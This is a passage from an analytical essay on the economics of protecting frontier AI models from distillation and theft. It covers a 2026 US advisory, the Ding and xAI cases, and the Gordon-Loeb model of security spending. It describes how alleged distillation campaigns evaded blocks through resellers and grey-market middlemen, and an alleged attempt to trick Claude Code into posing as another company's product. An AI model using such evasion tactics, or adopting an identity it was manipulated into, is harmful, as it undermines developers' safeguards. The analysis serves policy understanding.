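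### Copying through the front door

A competitor can acquire much of a model's ability through distillation, without stealing any files. It writes many prompts covering the skills it wants, sends them to the stronger model through an ordinary account, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad answers and trains its own model to give answers like the rest. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially valuable because they can teach the competitor's model how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude.

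The copier doesn't get the original weights, and it still needs computing power and a reasonably good model to start from. The resulting model may not be as good as the original. But the copier can skip much of the expensive work of finding out what good answers look like.

Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on someone else's model without permission. This form of copying has the most direct commercial cost for the original model's developer, because whoever does it is usually building a product that competes for the same customers, often at a lower price. Many leading Chinese models also have open weights, so other companies can host them and compete on price too.

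Developers collect some money from the companies that copy them, but not much. RAND estimated in 2024 that a billion tokens cost under $5,000 to produce. Newer models may be far more expensive to run, but even at a hundred times that rate, ten billion tokens would cost under $5 million, which is trivial compared with the billions a leading developer spends on computing power each year.

### The advisory of September 2026

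The most detailed public accusation so far is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the NSA (the American electronic intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI (the federal police and domestic security service). The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges. They said that the Chinese government was likely aware of this, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

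The agencies describe a business organised to avoid detection. The companies allegedly spread their requests across developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. They got around the restrictions on access from China through "transfer stations", a grey market of middlemen. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also tested the quality of the answers to notice if a developer had begun to feed them bad ones.

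The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software, and tried to trick it into operating as a MiniMax product.

The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's claim that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had already pointed to other omissions. DeepSeek said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. If the agencies are right, American companies paid part of the real cost of DeepSeek's models.

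At least one detail is hard to reconcile with the release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 had come out. Perhaps the agencies mean later updates of DeepSeek's models. The error, if it is one, doesn't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made before, but it is a reason not to treat every item on the lists as established.

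China rejected the accusation the next day. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called it baseless and without legal basis, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies all over the world, and accused the United States of double standards, saying that American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry added that China's progress in AI came from its own technological strength, according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

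Much of this reply defends distillation as a practice, which does not rebut the agencies' claims about the six companies. The charge of double standards has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report in the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own. The important difference is consent, since China says it encourages its companies to share their models openly, while the American agencies object to disguised access that breaks the developers' terms of use.

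Nobody knows how much money American developers have lost. The Associated Press reports that Kimi K3 has been gaining customers in the United States, some of whom see it as a cheaper alternative. Moonshot would presumably have had a model to sell even without distillation, so only some of those sales can count as damage from copying, and nobody has worked out how many. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, while the alleged campaigns were in progress. It might have grown faster without them, but any loss has evidently not been large enough to stop that growth.

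### How developers responded

Anthropic described several of these campaigns in its own report in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it had banned accounts, blocked the internet addresses of particular organisations and cut off suspicious requests as they came in. It also changed Claude to show only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full text for training another model. Earlier that year, the major American developers had pledged to work together against distillation.

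The agencies advise developers to go further and look for accounts that run around the clock without human pauses or reach their maximum usage immediately after opening. They also recommend undermining suspected copiers by varying the answers, limiting the depth of the reasoning, or quietly switching the account to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Developers can also add controlled noise to a model's output, a technique called differential privacy, though stronger protection can make the model less accurate and useful.

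None of this prevents copying completely. A copier can buy logs of conversations that legitimate customers had with a model through another company's service, and the developer sees only normal use. Stricter checks also affect honest customers. A company that runs automated software all night looks a lot like a copier, and a researcher who wants to read the model's full reasoning now gets a summary.

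When copying threatens their sales, developers watch for it, publish what they find, cooperate with competitors and even accept a slightly worse product. The profit motive is working here as its defenders say it does. But these measures do very little to stop someone from stealing the weights. Banning an account, for example, doesn't make it harder to bribe an engineer or plant a device in a data centre.

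Developers may take espionage seriously even if they report and do more about distillation. Distillation leaves traces in their customer records, while a successful spy may leave none, so they would have more to report about distillation even if they worried equally about both. Some defences against distillation are cheap and quick to apply, and a developer can undo them if customers complain. OpenAI's security overhaul after DeepSeek's release also made theft harder.

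Developers will not remove the opening that distillation uses, because to earn money from a model they have to let strangers question it, and its answers are what a copier needs. Teece observed that a company can rely on trade secrets only if it can put its product before the public and still keep the underlying technology secret. A language model only partly meets that condition. Its weights can stay on a guarded server, but each answer helps a copier reproduce some of what the model can do. The developer goes on selling as long as it earns more from its customers than it loses to the copiers among them.

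## Why intelligence services are harder to stop than rivals and criminals

The fourth premise of the profit argument is that defences against ordinary thieves also work against states, or will once a developer has scaled them up. That would be true if an intelligence service were just a richer criminal. RAND observed in 2024 that discussions of company security often leave out high-priority state operations. A defence planned without considering them can rely on traits most thieves share, such as giving up when a job gets too expensive or being afraid of a lawsuit.

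| | Criminal group | Rival company | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it want? | Money, from any victim | Better products, sooner | Whatever its government lacks, sometimes one particular model |
| What will it spend? | Less than it expects to earn | Possibly a lot, but only in ways it can hide | As much as the state's priorities allow |
| Does the law deter it? | Partly, if police can reach it | Usually | Hardly |
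| Does its use of the loot reveal the theft? | Usually, through a sale or a ransom demand | Often with weights, seldom with methods | Not if it keeps the loot to itself |
| Does it give up when the target hardens? | Yes, it picks an easier victim | Often, because it can do its own research | Seldom, it tries another route |

### What each thief wants and what it will spend

A criminal group wants money and will take it from any victim. It won't knowingly spend more on an attack than it expects to earn, and it also has to weigh the risk of prison. A frontier model is an awkward target because the file is worth nothing to the group until somebody pays for it.

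A rival company could justify spending a great deal on theft, since a stolen method might save it billions of dollars in computing power, but it is limited by the need for secrecy. It can hire a competitor's engineer and ask him leading questions, but it can't easily run a break-in with a hundred people, because any of them might later testify and its own auditors and lawyers would ask what the money was for.

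An intelligence service may steal a model to use it, to pass it to companies at home, or to learn what another country will soon be able to do. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, adds sabotage as a further aim, which would rarely earn a criminal any money.

A service can also reuse information across operations, which lowers the cost of each one. An article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that hackers linked to the Chinese state have spent more than a decade collecting personal data on Americans. One breach in 2015 exposed the security clearance files of more than 20 million federal employees, and another exposed the financial histories of some 145 million people. Together, such records show who is in debt and who might give in to pressure. The article promotes a company that builds secure communications systems and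 has a reason to stress the danger, but the economics are plausible. A service that already holds the data can look up an engineer at almost no extra cost, while a gang would have to research a developer's staff for a single job.

### When the target hardens

Criminals and intelligence services react differently to better defences. Suppose an attack on a developer costs a gang $500,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in $10 million. The gang can expect a profit of $500,000. If the developer improves its defences until the chance falls to 4 per cent, the gang can expect to lose $100,000, so it stays away.

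In practice the gang would give up sooner, because the developer only has to be a less profitable target than other companies. If attacking another company has an expected profit of $300,000, the gang will switch once its chance of success against the developer drops below 8 per cent.

Now suppose a service has orders to get this developer's newest model, which its government values at $2 billion. Even at a 4 per cent chance, an attempt is worth $80 million to the service and still costs $500,000. No other victim has that model, so there is nowhere else to go. The service can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance, seventeen of them would give it even odds of at least one success, for $8.5 million in total, and one success is all it needs. (Real attempts aren't independent, because a developer that notices one will look harder for the next. But the service can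 change its route as well, for instance from a software flaw to a supplier or an employee with debts.)

A service's government may instead accept any frontier model. The service can then choose the least guarded of several developers, so stronger security works much as it does against criminals, at least for the developer that improved it.

A good substitute can also make a theft less attractive. The Cipher Brief reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was as good as the models OpenAI and Anthropic were then selling. If he was right, a Chinese intelligence service had little to gain from stealing one of those American models. An unreleased model, or the methods for building the next one, would still be worth stealing.

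### How a theft comes to light

When a thief puts stolen technology into a product, the technology's owner can examine that product for evidence. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, collects several examples. In one, Autodesk, which makes design software, alleged that a competitor's program had the same peculiar bugs as its own, and that they could only have come from copying its code.

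The self-driving car company WeRide sued AllRide, a start-up founded by former WeRide executives. AllRide had publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of those executives left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The court thought this was enough for a preliminary injunction.

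A stolen language model sold publicly might be just as easy to recognise. Its developer could ask its own model and the suspected copy the same questions and compare the answers. It could also train its models in advance to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspected copy, although a careful thief might train that response away.

Stolen methods are much harder to trace than stolen weights. Beck Reed Riden points out that even the people who build AI models can't fully explain how they work, and outsiders can't see how a competitor trained one. A sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft when every laboratory keeps improving. A developer therefore has a poor chance of catching a rival that trains new models with its stolen methods, though it has a fair chance of catching one that sells its stolen weights.

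An intelligence service that runs a stolen model on its own machines does not put it on the market. The developer can learn of the theft only from traces in its own systems or from someone who knows about it, such as a defector or a friendly government. Unlike a shop that has lost stock, the developer has no losses to count when deciding whether better defences are worth the price.

### What trade secret law asks of the owner

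A developer that can identify the thief can use trade secret law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. The information must be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly. A court can order the defendant to stop and to pay damages, which can be up to tripled if the theft was wilful and malicious.

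The Act doesn't list which measures count as reasonable. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests what a frontier developer thinks will satisfy a judge. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI said it allowed only a small group to see its Grok model's code, required multifactor authentication for cloud storage, limited transfers out of the company and watched for unusual downloads. Employees signed confidentiality agreements, and those who left had to certify that they had returned or deleted everything. Most of these measures resemble the good industry practice at RAND's SL2.

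xAI says these measures did not stop an engineer, Xuechen Li, from uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account. A judge nevertheless found xAI likely to win its claim against Li and temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, which had offered him a job. If xAI's account is right, security that failed to stop Li was still legally sufficient, at least at that early stage.

An older case explains why courts don't require more. In 1969 the chemical company du Pont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret process. Before the plant had a roof, two photographers flew over it and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. They argued that they had done nothing wrong because they had flown in public airspace and had not trespassed.

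In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court decided that photographing du Pont's unfinished plant from the air was an improper way to discover its secret process. The judges said owners could be expected to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but they would not require du Pont to pay for an expensive cover over the building site to defeat a simple trick, or to guard against spying it could not anticipate, detect or prevent. The court was applying Texas law, decades before Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but its reasoning fits the Act's test, which requires only reasonable measures.

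The ruling makes economic sense when the spy works for another company. Without it, manufacturers would waste money on covering their building sites and competitors on aeroplanes. The threat of a lawsuit protects the process more cheaply than a temporary roof would, but only against spies who fear being sued. If a foreign satellite had taken the pictures, du Pont would have had no photographers to question, and it could have lost the secret for lack of a roof.

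Trade secret law therefore gives a developer little reason to go beyond reasonable precautions. Spending another $100 million on security may prevent thefts, but it hardly improves the developer's position in court. A judge might well expect more from a frontier developer than from a paint manufacturer, because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Even so, the *du Pont* judges did not require precautions against unusual and undetectable spying, which are largely the ones a company needs against a foreign intelligence service.

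### Whom the law can reach

A rival company is the easiest thief for the law to deter. A court can seize its bank accounts and stop its sales, which may drive its customers away. Criminals can hide in a country that won't extradite them, but they risk arrest whenever they travel. An intelligence officer who stays at home is following his government's orders, so it won't prosecute him. Foreign states also have broad immunity from lawsuits in American courts.

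The law can fail even against a rival. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight xAI employees left for OpenAI that summer. xAI accused two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code. OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets.

Judge Rita Lin agreed in February 2026, writing that the complaint did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Under California law, possessing a trade secret is not enough for liability. California courts also reject the theory, accepted in many other places, that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what he knows. Beck Reed Riden notes that the order keeping Li out of OpenAI made xAI's case harder still, because OpenAI could hardly have benefited from the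 work of someone who never started there.

xAI tried again with a narrower complaint, and on 15 June Lin dismissed it for good. She said xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a new employee to talk about his past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she held, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Only a successful appeal could revive the claims. xAI brought a separate suit against Li himself, whom federal prosecutors were also investigating.

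This means that a developer can't count on the courts once an employee has left for a competitor, even one in the same state, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI took anything. A developer that can't rely on lawsuits has a commercial reason to restrict what its employees can copy. Those restrictions also hinder an employee whom a foreign service has recruited, which slightly strengthens the profit argument.

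### An employee with a company abroad

Few real thieves fit into just one column of the table. The best-documented example in AI is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to join thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training and running AI models. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

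The original indictment, from March 2024, alleged that Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge so that he seemed to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. The indictment alleged that Google found the earlier uploads only after learning in late December 2023 that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing.

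In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

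On 1 September he sentenced Ding to twelve months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

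Each theft count carried up to ten years. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Judge Chhabria went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the crime. Federal guidelines base the recommended sentence for theft largely on the victim's financial loss, so such a low range suggests that the court attributed little or no measurable loss to Google, which still had its designs. A thief who copies something extremely valuable may therefore face a mild sentence if the copying does not hurt the owner's sales.

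Ding mostly behaved like a founder looking for money, and he was discovered because he had to tell investors what he knew and Google eventually heard about it. But he also applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, and prosecutors presented evidence that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. A jury and a judge disagreed, on the same evidence, about whether he was knowingly helping a state.

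The answer makes little difference to Google's defences. If a foreign service had recruited the same engineer and told him to stay in his job and keep quiet, he could have copied the same files in the same way. There would have been no investor conference, and Google might never have found the uploads. Chhabria's August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint. Whichever description is fairer, the theft worked against one of the richest technology companies in the world.

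The American government could reach further than Google. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions can hurt a foreign company that wants American customers or investors, but they matter much less to an intelligence service, and a developer can't impose them.

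### Rivals and criminals with a state behind them

A rival with a state's support can leave the theft to an intelligence service and sell products built with what the service steals. The developer can still examine those products, and courts or sanctions can block their sale in some countries. But the developer now faces a thief with a state's persistence, and the theft no longer depends on the rival's own budget or fear of being caught. If the service hands over methods and the rival uses them to train its own model, the developer can probably never prove anything against the rival.

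Some criminals also work for states. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker. American officials described him as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security and linked him to a recent attack on the US Treasury's network, according to Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*. Later that year they sanctioned Zhou Shuai, a data broker who they said had worked with Yin to steal and sell data from critical infrastructure networks. The State Department said both men had made large sums as hackers for hire for Chinese companies, according to RTTNews' *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025).

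Prosecutors also announced charges against Yin for crimes between 2013 and 2015. In 2014, the FBI began investigating the hacking group that officials linked him to. If the allegations are right, more than a decade of FBI attention did not make him stop.

A buyer like this changes how much a criminal can expect to earn. In the invented example, the gang gave up when its chance of earning $10 million fell to 4 per cent. If a government offered $200 million for that particular model, the same chance would be worth $8 million, and the gang would carry on. Its skills would be no better unless the government helped, but it would no longer switch to an easier victim or need to send the developer a ransom note. A developer that assumes criminals want quick money from anyone could therefore be wrong about some of them.

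### How far ordinary controls go

Defenders of the profit argument can accept all these differences and still say that the same basic controls stop most attempts, whoever makes them. This argument has some force, because intelligence services also use simple methods when they can, and some have no advanced tools. For example, stricter control over outgoing files could have stopped Ding's uploads, whether he was working for himself or for Beijing.

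Basic controls can also still improve security considerably. Arnold, a political scientist, cites an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI that compared the leading laboratories' security to Swiss cheese, though their security has probably changed since then.

Stopping most attempts is a poor measure of safety against an intelligence service. Most attacks on any large company are cheap and careless, so a company can stop nearly all of them and still be open to the few that a capable state has prepared for months. Stopping 99 of 100 attempts prevents most losses from fraud, but it doesn't protect a developer's model weights, because one successful attempt is enough to steal them.

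Some attacks also bypass ordinary controls. Arnold describes one from the Gladstone report that reconstructs the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. Multifactor authentication and employee background checks would not stop such an attack. The example does not prove that anyone could steal a frontier model this way, because frontier models are much larger and an architecture is far less than a set of weights.

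Arnold concludes that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". That is too sweeping, because many intelligence services can't mount the most advanced operations, and a developer with good ordinary controls and a strict policy on insiders may do quite well against them. The conclusion is much more convincing for the few states that can mount such operations, if they want a particular model badly enough. A developer would have to pay for measures that it needs only against these states, to prevent a theft that might never lose it a customer.

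## How much security a profit-seeking developer buys

A developer that cares only about profit will pay for a security measure if it expects the measure to save more money than it costs. Basic controls easily pass this test, but measures that work only against an intelligence service may not. The private optimum is the point where another dollar of protection would save less than a dollar, and economists have a standard model for finding it.

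### The Gordon-Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. They describe the information with three numbers. The loss, λ, is what a breach would cost the company. The threat probability, t, is the chance that somebody attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company buys no further protection.

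The expected loss from theft is the loss a theft would cause (λ) multiplied by the probability of an attack (t) and the probability that an attack succeeds (v). If a theft would cost a developer $4 billion, and there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack and a 50 per cent chance that an attack succeeds, the expected loss is $1 billion. Gordon and Loeb write L for t × λ, so the expected loss is vL.

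Spending an amount z on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), which they call the breach probability. They assume that every dollar helps, that each dollar helps less than the one before, and that no finite sum makes vulnerable information perfectly safe. The company's net benefit is the reduction in its expected loss minus what it spends:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

This is largest when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If S′ is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar, the private optimum z* satisfies

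−S′(z*, v) × L = 1

To continue the example, let the breach probability be 50 per cent divided by (1 + z/$250 million), one of the shapes Gordon and Loeb studied. The first $250 million halves the probability and saves $500 million. A second $250 million would cut it to a third of its original level and save only another $167 million. The developer does best to stop at $250 million, a quarter of its expected loss, and accept a 25 per cent chance that an attack succeeds.

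Gordon and Loeb found that the most profitable amount for a company to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss for two broad families of functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1). Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without added spending, z is the amount spent, and α and β describe how well the spending works. In most cases the best amount is well below the limit. The share is highest when protection is moderately effective, because a company needs little protection if it works very well and gains little from buying more if it works badly.

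### When the 37 per cent limit holds

Gordon and Loeb left open whether every breach function that meets their assumptions obeys the limit. Four years later, Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that some don't. He considered a threat that a company can remove completely by spending a sum b, where spending z lowers the breach probability from v to v(1 − z/b)^k. In the limiting case, where k is 2 and b equals an expected loss of $1 billion, the company does best by spending $500 million, half the expected loss, which leaves a quarter of the original risk.

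Perfect safety breaks one of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, but Willemson explained how to alter the tail of the function so that it meets all of them and the share of the expected loss worth spending still comes arbitrarily close to 50 per cent. Without a technical smoothness requirement, the share could approach 100 per cent. This happens when risk falls almost in a straight line as spending rises, because if every dollar up to complete safety saved slightly more than a dollar, a company would keep paying until it had spent nearly its whole expected loss.

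The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later proved the limit for a much larger class of functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on applying the model. *SECAdvisor* (2023) gives the condition that the breach function must be log-convex, so each extra million dollars can cut the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the million before. Willemson's function fails this condition because the last dollars before perfect safety remove a rapidly growing share of the remaining risk. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes Baryshnikov's proof as holding in full generality, which is too strong given Willemson's counterexamples.

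Let g be the breach probability as a fraction of its original level, so that g = 1 when the company spends nothing. If ln g is convex, its slope at z* is no steeper than its average slope between zero and z*, which gives z* × (−g′) ≤ −g ln g. At the private optimum, −g′ × vL = 1, so z* ≤ vL × (−g ln g). The maximum of −g ln g is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, which it reaches when g = 1/e. A company that spends the full 37 per cent of vL therefore still keeps 37 per cent of its original risk.

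Attackers who respond to defences complicate this result. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that a defender who follows Gordon and Loeb's version will generally spend too little. In some cases a defender may rationally spend as much as the whole potential loss. That is plausible against a gang, because a gang gives up once an attack is no longer profitable, and the last bit of spending can therefore remove the threat altogether. It would not remove the threat from a state that has to have one particular model.

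The 37 per cent limit is a reasonable rule of thumb for ordinary security but is less reliable for SL5, because some SL5 measures, such as cutting a network off from the outside world, do little until they are complete.

### Information too vulnerable to defend

Gordon and Loeb found that it can be a mistake for a company to spend most on protecting its most vulnerable information. In their second family of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, spending a certain sum squares that probability. The sum would reduce a 50 per cent probability to 25 per cent, but a 99 per cent probability only to about 98 per cent. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) also notes that, in such cases, protection becomes extremely expensive as vulnerability approaches certainty.

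The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both men taught, advised that companies may get a better return from protecting information of medium vulnerability. A developer that followed this advice might spend heavily on stopping criminals, whom it can stop, and hardly anything on stopping a leading intelligence service, which it probably can't. But the result depends on the breach function. In the first family, the best amount to spend keeps rising with vulnerability.

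Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because they assumed a company that cares only about average outcomes, not how widely they vary. A company that feared for its survival would buy more security than they recommend.

They also assumed a single threat, whereas thieves can choose among many ways to steal a frontier developer's model. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing a model by hacking the network, 28 per cent by recruiting an employee and 25 per cent by tampering with a supplier's equipment, and that it picks the best route. Suppose also that the developer can cut the chance of success on any route to 3 per cent by securing it. If the developer secures the network, the state recruits an employee instead, and its chance falls only to 28 per cent. Securing employees as well lowers it to 25 per cent. The developer has to secure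 all three routes to lower it to 3 per cent.

If the theft would cost the developer $5 billion, the three measures save $0.1 billion, $0.15 billion and $1.1 billion in that order. If each measure costs $0.4 billion, together they save $1.35 billion for $1.2 billion, so they are worth buying as a package. But no single measure pays for itself on its own, so a manager who insists that each one does will buy none of them. This breaks the assumption that each dollar helps less than the one before.

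### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer would lose $20 billion if rivals or criminals stole its best model and methods, because the thieves would use them to take its customers. It would lose only $5 billion if a state stole them, because the state would mostly keep them to itself. The developer can improve its security in three steps. Step A tightens controls on employees and outgoing data, step B adds protection designed to counter states, and step C isolates the most sensitive work.

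| Protection | Yearly chance of theft by rivals or criminals | Yearly chance of theft by a state | Expected yearly loss | Saving from this step | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 30% | $3.5bn | | |
| Step A | 2% | 25% | $1.65bn | $1.85bn | $0.3bn |
| Step B | 1% | 12% | $0.8bn | $0.85bn | $1.5bn |
| Step C | 0.5% | 3% | $0.25bn | $0.55bn | $6bn |

The expected loss at baseline is 10 per cent of $20 billion plus 30 per cent of $5 billion, or $3.5 billion. Step A saves six times its cost, nearly all of it by stopping rivals and criminals. Step B costs $650 million more than it saves, and C costs eleven times what it saves. The developer therefore stops at A. (Buying A and B would cost $1.8 billion a year, about half of the original expected loss and well above the 37 per cent limit.)

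A company that does this has cut the risk from ordinary thieves by four fifths and rejected only the spending that would lose it money. But a state still has a 25 per cent chance of stealing from it each year, or a 58 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three years. Step C would reduce the three-year chance to about 9 per cent.

### When a state's theft costs the company more

The answer depends heavily on the $5 billion, which is the hardest number to estimate. Let X be the private loss from a theft by a state, in billions of dollars. Step B lowers the state's chance by 13 percentage points and saves another $0.2 billion by stopping ordinary thieves, so it pays when

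0.2 + 0.13X ≥ 1.5

which means from $10 billion. Step C lowers the state's chance by 9 points and pays when

0.1 + 0.09X ≥ 6

or from about $66 billion.

These large sums are modest fractions of a leading developer's value. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. At that valuation, B would be worth its cost if a theft by a state destroyed about 1 per cent of the company's value, and C if it destroyed about 7 per cent. At November's offer price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, those thresholds would be 0.9 and 6 per cent. For a developer worth $100 billion, they would be a tenth and two thirds.

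This is a good argument for the profit claim. As developers become more valuable, security measures against states that once looked absurdly expensive start to pay for themselves on profit alone. A loss of 1 per cent is easy to imagine if the state passes stolen methods to companies that compete abroad. A loss of 7 per cent is harder to believe, since stolen models become outdated quickly and the developer would keep its complementary assets.

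A more valuable model also attracts more attacks. If a state's chance of success doubled at every level of protection, B would break even at the original loss of $5 billion. But the company can respond only to dangers it knows about, and the most capable thieves leave little evidence. If managers thought a state was only a third as likely to succeed as it really was, they would not buy B until the loss reached $30 billion.

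### What SL4 and SL5 cost

No developer has published a price for SL4 or SL5, so the real costs are much less certain than those in the example. At SL4, a developer has to leave few enough ways to reach the weights that it can check them comprehensively, often by hand. RAND expects this to reduce productivity, convenience and efficiency significantly more than the lower levels do, and possibly to require changes to how data centres are set up.

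RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The restricted interfaces that RAND recommends at SL3 and above would reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

In his essay for IFP, Nevo expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, the largest dollar estimate for SL5. He doesn't say how much of this a developer would have spent on ordinary data centres anyway, and only the rest is the cost of security. He also recommends first building small pilot facilities, which could run models but not train them from scratch.

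Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on Anthropic's security team, gave a different estimate in a February 2024 talk, guessing that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $17.5 billion for the quarter, or $70 billion a year, so a third would be more than $23 billion a year. That is three times the combined cost of steps A, B and C in the example.

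Ladish said that his guess wasn't well calibrated, and it may now be out of date, because a company that buys three times as many chips doesn't need a security team three times as large, although the cost of protecting the chips themselves does grow with their number. Ladish thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. Her estimate was informal, but it fits a company that stops around step A.

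Spending more at the last minute can't remove all of the delay. RAND warned that parts of SL5 might take years to implement, and Ladish took RAND's work to mean that the necessary research could last as long as five years. Nevo proposes a government-run national programme of two to three years. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues say developers must approach chip makers while a chip's architecture is still being designed, because security features take years to develop. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of the checks that the AI chip itself would control under the draft.

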